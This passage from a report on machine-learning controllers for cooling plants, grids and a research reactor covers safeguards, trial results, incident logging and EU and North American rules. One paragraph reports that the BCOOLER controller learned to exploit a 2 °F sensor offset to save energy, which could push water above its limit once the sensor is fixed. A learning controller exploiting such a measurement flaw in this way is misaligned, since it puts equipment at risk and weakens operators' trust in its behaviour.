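3. A monitor watches continuously for violations of the safety constraints.
4. After a violation, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
5. It makes that switch smoothly, to avoid sudden changes.
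6. The cloud program and the site stay in constant communication.
7. The site's ordinary rules are ready to take over as the fallback controller.
8. An operator can override the system at any time.

Only the first two of the eight safeguards stop a bad command before it reaches the equipment. Gamble and Gao give no figures for how often any of them had to act, so readers can't tell which ones mattered.

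The developers also kept the controller to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Even so, the reported savings in energy per unit of cooling rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to about 30% nine months later. If cooling takes 10% of a site's electricity, a 30% saving on cooling reduces the site's total use by 3%.

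The baseline was the same plant's performance before AI control. This is a weak comparison because the measured improvement includes the effects of any other changes, such as a repaired chiller or better sensors. The chart shows a trailing twelve-month figure, but direct control had been running for only about nine months, so the figure can't represent a full year of direct control. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, as training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. They may be right, but software fixes and a gradual widening of the operating range would produce the same rising line.

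*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a report that the earlier recommendations cut Google's cooling energy by 40%, but notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and reproducibility. The 40% and the 30% probably have different baselines, so they don't show that advice worked better than direct control.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of system it was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because it might have been predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the plant. DeepMind and Google staff later described its algorithm as similar to a reinforcement learning method they used elsewhere. The label matters little to an owner, because in either case the decisions came from models fitted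 to data and needed the same limits.

### A university campus and a shopping centre

The best evidence so far comes from two trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the trials, one at a university's chiller plant and the other at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learning controller, BCOOLER, chose up to twelve settings every five minutes, including chilled-water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers running.

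BCOOLER controlled the plants under supervision. Trane's rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER's commands had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. The building management system could also alter a command before it reached the equipment. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off if a recommendation made them uncomfortable. Someone at Trane then had to flip the switch by hand to restore BCOOLER's control, which is a stricter condition than an automatic timer.

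Fifty-nine of the limits applied to commands, such as a chilled-water setpoint between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), and the program could guarantee compliance by discarding any command outside its limits. Another 24 applied to measurements, such as the resulting water temperature. The program could only predict the measurements, so it could not guarantee that they would stay within the limits, and the building managers accepted a small amount of violation.

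#### A fairer comparison

Each trial lasted three months, and the two controllers alternated daily, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The analysts grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group, so that cooler days alone would not count as a saving for BCOOLER.

By this measure BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, so the savings over a typical neglected plant would probably be larger. But tuning the existing controller would achieve some of that larger saving without a learning system, so an owner should try it first.

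The savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs near capacity and there are few settings to choose from. The trials took place between seasons, so including a hot summer might lower the average. As in Google's data centres, savings grew over time. The engineers suggested possible reasons but could not separate their effects: more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement.

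BCOOLER stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. Both sometimes broke a limit because people had set it too tight. An average rate is useful for judging comfort, but it doesn't show how far the worst violation went past the limit or how long it lasted.

#### What went wrong

The first problem was in the training data. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in the old records. If a plant always runs two pumps at a given load, its records can't show what three would do. The neural network learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, without taking its own actions into account. Its predictions were accurate on the old data, which made the fault easy to miss.

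The engineers found the flaw in BCOOLER's model by checking its predictions in cases where they already knew the answer. At a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling), two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. A model that predicts the same energy for one chiller as for two has not learned how the number of chillers affects energy use. The engineers eventually combined many such checks into one score, and they relied on it more than on ordinary prediction error when deciding whether to put a new model into service. They also discarded the old controller's records, although these outnumbered BCOOLER's own by about ten to one.

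To get better data, the engineers let BCOOLER experiment on the live plant. It made a decision every five minutes, and in 5% of them, or about fourteen a day, it chose an action that looked promising but uncertain. The engineers also retrained the model every day, and an owner can't return a controller to shadow mode for weeks after each daily update. Safety therefore had to depend on the command limits and the automatic return to Trane's rules, neither of which changed with the model.

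Writing down the limits was harder than expected. Facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted command, so control reverted to the rule-based system. In other cases, engineers noticed Trane's controller doing something sensible that BCOOLER's limits prohibited, so they relaxed those limits.

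The engineers did not leave every decision to the model. They wrote rules by hand for choosing how many chillers to run. Chillers could not start or stop more than once every two hours, so that choice required looking two hours ahead, and the model's horizon was only fifteen minutes. The engineers did not change the order in which chillers took turns, because its effects last for weeks. The 9 and 13% results therefore came from the learned model and the hand-written rules together.

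At one point, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at exactly 45 °F in the pipe. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the model adapted. Anyone who services a sensor that a learning controller uses should tell the controller's operators first.

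The account of this trial is more convincing than Google's earlier one because it discloses these problems. It also shows how much engineering the saving required. The team concluded that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked, and it had no time to test which of its own fixes had helped.

### Other data centres

A simpler learned model has also worked in a large commercial data centre. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a controller for fan speeds and water flow that first made random changes within safe bounds to see how temperatures responded. It fitted a linear model to the results and planned ahead with it, replanning at every step to correct for errors. Each coefficient in a linear model is the predicted effect of one input, such as a fan's speed, on one temperature. An engineer can check that each coefficient has the right sign and a plausible size, which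 isn't possible with the weights of a neural network.

More recently, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reported savings of 14 to 21% from reinforcement learning in a production data centre, trained on existing records. These savings are similar to the results from the two buildings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that deployment evidence has lagged behind the algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

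### A voltage controller in Jiangsu

The best-known grid case comes from Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that developers deployed a prototype in the Jiangsu control centre. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and could calculate an action in under 20 milliseconds. Shi and Wang (2019) presented its forerunner, Grid Mind, as a system for autonomous grid dispatch and control. They worked at the California research institute of State Grid, the company that runs most of China's network.

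The prototype was described as "deployed", but the evidence for its effectiveness comes from numerical studies on real snapshots of the grid. These show that the software could read live data and calculate a good answer. They don't show that its commands changed the voltage at any power station, so the case is better evidence for using such software in shadow mode or to give advice than for giving it direct control.

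*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail on closely related work with the same grid. The team collected 10,433 snapshots from January to March 2020 and treated each as a case that needed correcting. The controller could set each power plant's voltage target between 0.9 and 1.1 times the nominal value. A simulator then calculated whether every voltage and line flow was within its limits. The table shows the results on the 1,000 snapshots kept back for testing.

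| Method | Cases not solved | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 tries | 13 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness in its actions | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, always choosing its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Network trained to copy successful actions | 21 | 1 |

The learned controllers were much faster, but random settings solved more cases. At least eight of the 21 cases that the copying network failed to solve therefore had a solution. Nobody would try random voltages on real power stations, but a program could test them in a simulator and send only a setting that works. As in the simulated competitions, simple search performed better than one might expect.

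Zhou and colleagues collected about 115 snapshots a day. If the grid needed correcting that often, a failure rate of 2.1% would leave two or three cases a day for an operator or another program to handle. The true rate could well be higher, because the researchers divided the snapshots at random, so a test case could come from minutes before or after a training case, and no snapshots came from summer. They also judged success only by the grid's present state, without the N-1 check of what would happen if a single component failed.

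European grid operators have mostly kept to simulations and advisory tools. Staff from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO worked on the simulated benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues published in 2025, and the tool in TenneT's control room recommends actions but does not use a trained model. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* attributes the limited use of reinforcement learning on real grids to strict safety requirements and to the method's poor handling of rare disturbances and unfamiliar network layouts. For grid batteries and wind farms, detailed public accounts of a learning controller in live use, with a baseline and a list of failures, are hard to find, and owners have little reason to publish them because they compete in electricity markets.

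### The Purdue reactor

*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that engineers had adjusted a US reactor's power remotely and automatically for the first time. Automatic control does not require a learned model, so this result alone does not show that a learning system controlled the reactor.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a press release from July, almost certainly describes the same experiment. The reactor, PUR-1, is a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team first adjusted its power with a conventional digital control loop. It then made the loop "further autonomous" with a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system linked computers in Idaho, a cloud service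 in Virginia and the reactor in real time. Its commands moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand.

A learning system took part, but in a small role. It worked on one auxiliary rod used for fine adjustments, and the reactor's own safety systems could override it. The release does not specify whether the model chose each movement or only adjusted the conventional loop. It also omits the duration, the baseline, how much steadier the power became, and what the rod would do if the link to Idaho failed.

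Other work at the same reactor is more cautious. In slides from March, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, sets out a semi-autonomous design in which the learned parts never have a free choice:

1. A learned model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or holding steady power.
2. Written rules restrict the actions available in that state.
3. A second learned model forecasts what would follow each remaining action.
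4. A rule-based scoring system rules out any action forecast to break a safety constraint, and picks the best of the rest.

The forecast in the third step is the weak point, because the last step can reject only the dangers that the forecast shows. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) describes a simulated copy of the reactor that stays synchronised with it and recommends actions. The researchers tested the copy's estimates and short-term forecasts over a full operating cycle, and they treat autonomous control as still to be evaluated.

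### What PJM stopped doing

*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments that PJM dropped. Such accounts are rarer than reports of success. None of the experiments controlled equipment, but the reasons they failed would also apply to a controller.

One project used machine learning to forecast how much power PJM would exchange with its neighbours. The model did exceptionally well on some connections, and PJM planned to put it into service. But the project team, formed in 2019, consisted of volunteers with other jobs. PJM had nobody to evaluate and maintain the model, and it cancelled the project. A learning controller left without maintenance would be worse than a cancelled one, because it could keep issuing commands as the grid changed.

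Two other projects worked technically but gave staff nothing to act on. One was built to detect unusual bids in a market where a member's default had caused large losses. It could show that a bid was unusual but not that anything was wrong with it, and changes in the market's data kept breaking the displays. The other was built to detect unusual patterns in local demand. Staff could watch a storm cross the map as a trail of anomalies, but the display didn't help them decide how to respond. A monitor for a learning controller could have the same problem if nobody has decided in advance what action each alarm should lead to.

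PJM kept people in charge in two cases closer to operations. In the first, it tested models that read outage tickets to identify when new equipment was about to enter service, a job its staff found slow and prone to error. The best model balanced false alarms and misses reasonably well, but each company wrote its tickets differently, and preparing the text took too much work. The second case followed a violent windstorm in 2022, when PJM ordered a utility to cut power to some customers before another failure could cause cascading outages. Sixteen transmission lines or other elements were out, while PJM's tools were designed for one failure and one overload at a time. Researchers later developed a method that calculates the smallest power cut that would relieve several overloads at once, and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but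 after an internal discussion PJM's staff suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan.

Few of these projects failed because a model was inaccurate, so anyone assessing a proposed controller should ask who will look after it in three years, as well as how it scored in tests.

### The Iberian blackout

The most serious recent failure of voltage control involved conventional equipment. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In a factual report published that October, an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributed no part of the blackout to a learning controller.

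In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and switching more lines into service, among other steps. These measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Shortly before 12:33, generators in southern Spain began to disconnect. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which made more generators disconnect. About 27 seconds passed between the first large loss and the complete collapse.

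Part of the explanation is that Spanish solar and wind farms mostly ran at a fixed *power factor*, meaning that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced, whatever the voltage. A farm producing 100 MW might absorb 20 megavars, which helps to hold the voltage down. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 megavars, and if it disconnects, it absorbs none. In both cases the voltage rises when the grid needs it to fall. The Spanish government's inquiry also found that several conventional power stations required to control voltage had absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

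As generators dropped out, frequency fell, and relays cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This last automatic defence is the right response to a shortage of power, but removing load also raises voltage, and the relays could not stop the collapse.

The main lesson for the owner of a learning controller is that it can obey every limit on real power and still cause side effects. For example, a controller that cuts solar output when prices turn negative can raise the voltage if the inverters run at a fixed power factor. The effect adds up if one program does this at many sites at once. The controller's tests should include the reactive power that each command adds or removes, and the loss of neighbouring generators at high voltage.

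### How far to trust the record

No documented case has come to light of a learning controller contributing to a blackout or damaging grid equipment. This is only mildly reassuring, because these controllers have had few opportunities to do either. The table describes each of the main pilots in the same terms.

| | Google's data centres | Campus and mixed-use building | Jiangsu voltage work | Purdue reactor |
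|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Cooling plant | Chillers, pumps and cooling towers | Power plants' voltage targets, in calculations | One auxiliary control rod |
| Authority | Advice from 2016, supervised control by 2018 | Supervised control | Live command not established | Fine adjustments; the learned model's share is unclear |
| Limits | Checks in the cloud and on site; a narrow range | 59 on commands, 24 on measurements | Voltage and line limits | The reactor's own safety systems |
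| Fallback controller | On-site rules | Trane's rules | Not reported | Not reported |
| Duration | About nine months | Three months each, on alternate days | Snapshots from three months | Not reported |
| Baseline | The plant's own past | A tuned rule-based controller | Random settings | Not reported |
| Result | 12% saving, rising to about 30% | 9% and 13% savings | About 2% of test cases unsolved | Steady power, without figures |
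| Failures reported | None | Bad data, conflicting limits, returns to the rules | The unsolved cases | None |
| Who reported it | DeepMind and Google | DeepMind, Google and Trane | State Grid's researchers and a university co-author | The laboratory that took part |

The people who built or ran each system wrote these accounts. They may still be accurate, and outsiders could hardly have obtained the data. But the builders chose the sites and decided when to stop and whether to publish, so a company whose trial went badly could have said nothing. PJM was unusually frank about its abandoned projects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats even the two building trials as field experiments rather than evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

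The pilots also measured savings far better than they measured risk. A few months of alternating days can reveal a 9% saving but can't rule out a rare failure. BCOOLER controlled each site for roughly 45 days, or 90 in total. A controller that caused a serious failure once every five years of operation, on average, would still have had about a 95% chance of finishing both trials without one.

Because of that gap, a controller that looks profitable in a trial can lose money over the long run. Suppose a plant spends €1 million a year on energy for cooling, and a learning controller saves 9%, or €90,000. If the controller also causes one extra failure every twenty years, at a cost of €2 million, the failures cost €100,000 a year on average, and the owner loses €10,000 a year overall. A trial with 45 days of learned control would measure the saving quite well, but the chance of such a failure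 occurring in those 45 days is less than 1%.

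## Keeping records, reporting failures and meeting the rules

A failure too rare to appear in a trial can still happen in routine operation, and investigators can then use only the records the system was already keeping. According to the expert whom Wilden interviewed, most utilities' records are not good enough for such an investigation.

### What to record

For each command, the log should hold:

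- the inputs as the controller received them, with the age of each reading and any substitute values
- the versions of the forecasting model, the learning controller and the filter
- the proposed command, the filter's decision and the command sent
- the limits and margins in force, and who last changed them
- the device's response, from its own report and from an independent meter
- which controller was in charge
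- the alarms on the operator's screen and what the operator did

Records have to keep the inputs as the controller received them, because many databases later correct faulty readings. If a load meter froze at 14 MW and the database later replaced that reading with the true 17 MW, an investigator would wrongly conclude that the controller had failed to respond to the higher load.

A version number is useful only if the owner also keeps a copy of that version. An engineer can then feed the recorded inputs into the stored model and check that it proposes the same command. This check is worth running on an ordinary day, because a different result means something is missing from the log. If the controller sometimes experiments, as BCOOLER did, those actions should be marked in the log.

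The log needs little storage. Fifty batteries that each receive 288 commands a day, with 200 recorded values per command, produce about 23 megabytes a day. The log should be on a separate computer where the learning controller can add entries but not change existing ones, with a copy on site in case the link to that computer fails.

### One overload, four possible causes

Suppose the 10 MW battery is charging at 3 MW while its on-site check is out of service for maintenance. The inverter changes its output by at most 2 MW a minute. This invented log covers the next five minutes.

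| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | Forecast local load until 18:05 is 14 MW; transformer rating 20 MW, margins 2 MW, charging limit 4 MW |
| 18:00:02 | Learning controller proposes charging at 7 MW; filter sends 4 MW |
| 18:00:32 | Inverter reaches 4 MW |
| 18:02:10 | Transformer meter reads 21 MW, of which 17 MW is local load |
| 18:02:15 | Overload alarm appears on the operator's screen |
| 18:03:40 | Operator orders charging down to 1 MW |
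| 18:05:10 | Inverter reaches 1 MW; transformer meter reads 18 MW |

The overload happened because the load was 3 MW above the forecast and the margins covered only 2 MW. The proposal of 7 MW looks suspicious, but the filter corrected it. The limit was right for the forecast, since 20 − 14 − 2 = 4 MW. The operator responded in 85 seconds, within the two minutes that the owner's procedure allows.

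Other faults could have produced the same reading of 21 MW:

| Fault | Forecast load | Actual load | Charging limit in force | Proposed | Sent | Alarm to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad forecast | 14 MW | 17 MW | 4 MW | 7 MW | 4 MW | 85 seconds |
| Bad command | 14 MW | 14 MW | 4 MW | 7 MW | 7 MW | 85 seconds |
| Wrong limit | 14 MW | 14 MW | 9 MW | 7 MW | 7 MW | 85 seconds |
| Late override | 14 MW | 17 MW | 4 MW | 7 MW | 4 MW | 160 seconds |

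A bad command reaches the inverter only if the filter also fails, so both faults need fixing. In the wrong-limit case, the filter worked correctly, but someone had entered the transformer's rating incorrectly as 25 MW. The late override prolonged the overload but didn't start it. Without records of the proposed command and the limit in force, an investigator could not tell a bad command from a wrong limit.

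The clocks must also agree. If the transformer meter's clock ran three minutes slow, the log would show the load at 17 MW by 17:59:10, before the charging command, and it would look as if the controller had ordered charging when the load was already high. Investigators of the August 2003 North American blackout lost a great deal of time because the recorders' clocks disagreed. A North American standard now requires grid disturbance recorders to stay within two milliseconds of universal time. For a battery that receives a command every five minutes, agreement to within a second is enough, unless investigators also need to know which relay tripped first.

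### Which changes need fresh approval

An approval covers the system that engineers tested, and several kinds of change turn it into a different one.

| Change | What to repeat | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Replay and simulation, then shadow mode or a small live range | The operations manager, on evidence from someone outside the development team |
| Wider limit or smaller margin | The calculation from ratings, and tests of the filter at the new bounds | The engineer responsible for the equipment, plus the network company if its equipment is affected |
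| New equipment or a recalibrated sensor | Checks of units, delay and response; a rehearsal of the fallback | The same engineer and the operations manager |
| Vendor update | Everything required for a retrained model, unless the vendor can show that the change is smaller | The owner, never the vendor alone |

Someone other than the person who made a change should approve it. An operator should be able to tighten a limit immediately in an emergency and have the change reviewed the next day, but widening a limit should always require approval first. The owner should also keep the previous version ready to restore and, given ERCOT's experience in December 2022, avoid optional changes just before winter.

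If a controller retrains daily, signing off on every new model is impractical. The owner can instead approve the retraining procedure, including the data it may use, the automatic tests each new model must pass, and fixed command limits that retraining cannot alter. Any change to these then needs a signature.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to "high-risk" systems. In energy, these are AI systems intended as *safety components* in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas or heating.

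These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The duties for energy systems now apply from **2 December 2027**.

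A system already in service on that date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amended article doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a design change, so an owner relying on the exemption needs good change records.

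#### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Separate clauses exclude systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

A vendor could describe a battery controller that trades for profit as optimisation, but that would not exempt it from the high-risk rules if a bad command could injure someone. The clause that brings such systems back under those rules does not include property, so an optimiser that could ruin a transformer without endangering anyone seems to fall outside them.

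To count as high-risk, a system must also be used by a "critical entity" that a national government has designated under a separate EU law, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same controller can therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another. Governments can designate storage operators, companies that aggregate many small devices, district heating operators, and gas companies from production to supply.

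The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), written before the amended definition became law, also take into account whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. A learning controller behind a conventional filter and protection relays is therefore less likely to count as a safety component. A learned safety filter or a learned monitor that triggers the fallback is more likely to count, because the draft covers systems that trigger a safe stop or supervise another safety system. The strictest duties therefore apply to the learned parts that the owner relies on for safety.

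The examples are harder to apply because the same control-room tool could easily fit both a high-risk description and an excluded one. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page with draft examples, treats a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. The page excludes a system that detects such anomalies for an operator to check, because it only "enriches" the decision.

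Demand forecasting is outside the high-risk class. 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalance are also outside it, although the European Commission accepts that a malfunction in them could affect grid stability. The stated reason is that their link to harm is indirect, but that is doubtful if the forecast feeds directly into automatic dispatch.

None of the electricity examples involves a system that sends setpoints to equipment. The closest comparison is a system that adjusts traffic lights, which is classed as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that having a person approve each action doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

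#### Oversight, logging and responsibility

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A utility that builds its own controller has both sets of duties.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it to log events automatically and to let people understand its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. Whichever party controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. Six months is too short for a system that is under the most strain in winter, because January's logs could be deleted before the next winter. The Act does not require a person to approve every command, so an operator who approves a permitted range of commands and can stop the controller may satisfy the oversight duty.

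Providers of energy systems assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. A declaration of conformity is therefore weaker evidence than a buyer might assume, and the buyer has good reason to ask for the test results behind it.

A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by using an ordinary one for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A utility that buys an optimiser with that restriction and uses it to prevent overloads could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's documents.

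#### Reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone dies, and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it permanently disables a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ended overnight might therefore not count as irreversible, however many people it affected.

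Energy companies will report most failures under two older EU laws, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. These already require infrastructure companies to report significant disruptions, so the draft guidance limits AI Act reports from the energy sector to breaches of fundamental rights, such as when a program repeatedly cuts power to low-income areas first. Under NIS2, a company sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that.

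This avoids duplicate reports, but it can make a fault shared by several companies harder to spot. The older laws require the company that suffers the disruption to report it, whereas the AI Act puts the duty on the provider. If one vendor's faulty update causes small failures at ten utilities, each utility may know only about its own. A purchase contract can help by requiring the vendor to tell every customer about a failure at any of them.

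Under the Act, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. Retraining a controller every night could destroy the evidence, so switching to the fallback controller should also stop retraining and save a copy of the model.

### North America

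NERC's reliability standards, mandatory in the United States and much of Canada, assign duties to organisations regardless of the tools they use. A transmission operator must keep its part of the grid within limits and assess its condition at least every 30 minutes. If a learned model misses an overload, the operator is still responsible for the violation, even if a vendor supplied the model. US penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

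Other standards overlap with the AI Act. They require companies to report major events, normally within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. For more critical control systems, companies must also authorise changes to a recorded software configuration and check how those changes affect security. A company that treats a new file of model weights as data could install it without these steps, so its procedures should list such files as software.

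The standards mostly leave out small equipment. Owners of inverter-connected plants generally have to register with NERC only if the plant is about 20 MVA or larger and connects to lines of at least 60 kV. The 10 MW battery is too small, and so is each battery in the fleet of 100,000 homes described earlier, even though one bad command to the whole fleet could do harm.

### New York and Britain

New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to require gas, water and electric utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. Walton (2026) describes the decision as an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. Utilities must explain how they use AI and state the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The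 first reports were due within 60 days of the vote.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which is direct control. The requirement covers reporting and does not limit what a system may do. Even so, it would give the regulator an inventory, which most other regulators lack. The inventory would be more useful if it also recorded whether each system forecasts, advises or sends commands.

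In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem wants AI to be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and asks companies to match their governance, risk assessment and staff skills to the risk of each use. The guidance is voluntary, but network companies are still bound by their licences and by electricity safety law, whether or not a learned model made the decision.

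### Why certification is difficult

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as disconnecting a battery when its cells overheat. The main general standard, IEC 61508, ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, a function that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

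Testing alone can't demonstrate this. Ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years, by the earlier formula for clean trials, and the count restarts whenever the model changes. For software, the standard therefore relies mainly on the development process. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, and test that code. A neural network has no line of code that an assessor could match to a requirement such as "disconnect above 60 °C".

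The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only briefly, advising against its use to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI components into three classes: those that can meet existing safety standards, those that need additional measures to do so, and those with no known way to meet the standards. But a technical report contains only guidance, so an assessor cannot certify a system against it.

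*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) directs the Commission to add binding health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machines. These may eventually affect equipment such as compressors, but they won't cover a whole grid controller.

For now, the practical solution is to keep the learned model out of the safety function. An assessor can certify a relay or a simple filter by the usual methods, provided the learning controller can't disable it or change its settings. A buyer should read the scope of any certificate, because a "certified" battery system may have a certificate that covers its temperature cut-off but not the program that chooses its output.

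### Does AI need its own reliability rules?

Supporters of relying on existing law argue that somebody is already responsible for the result. Before the 2003 blackout, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't notice for more than an hour. Investigators still listed the company's poor awareness of its own grid among the main causes, and in 2005 the US Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards. The same reasoning would have applied if the alarm software had been a neural network.

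Rules that cover only AI would also miss many of the failures that matter. The fixed power factors in Spain had nothing to do with learning, and ERCOT's software subtracted a holiday adjustment twice, an error that could occur in any program. Companies would also spend time arguing over definitions, as the two anomaly detectors show.

Supporters of specific rules can reply that penalties come only after a failure. If a poorly tested controller fails once in twenty years, its owner may save money in the other nineteen and see no reason to test more. Existing procedures also tend to be written for software that stays the same between approved updates, which a model that retrains every day does not.

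The threat of a penalty probably makes a large transmission operator test properly beforehand, because it faces regular audits and heavy fines. The threat is a much weaker incentive for a company that runs thousands of home batteries and has no duties under the reliability standards.

New rules would therefore do the most good if they applied to each program according to how much power it can control, whether or not it learned its behaviour. A regulator could require any company that controls more than, say, 100 MW of small devices to keep command logs, limit how fast the devices' combined power changes, and report failures. Such a rule would cover a faulty timer as well as a faulty neural network, and measuring megawatts is much easier than deciding whether something is a safety component.
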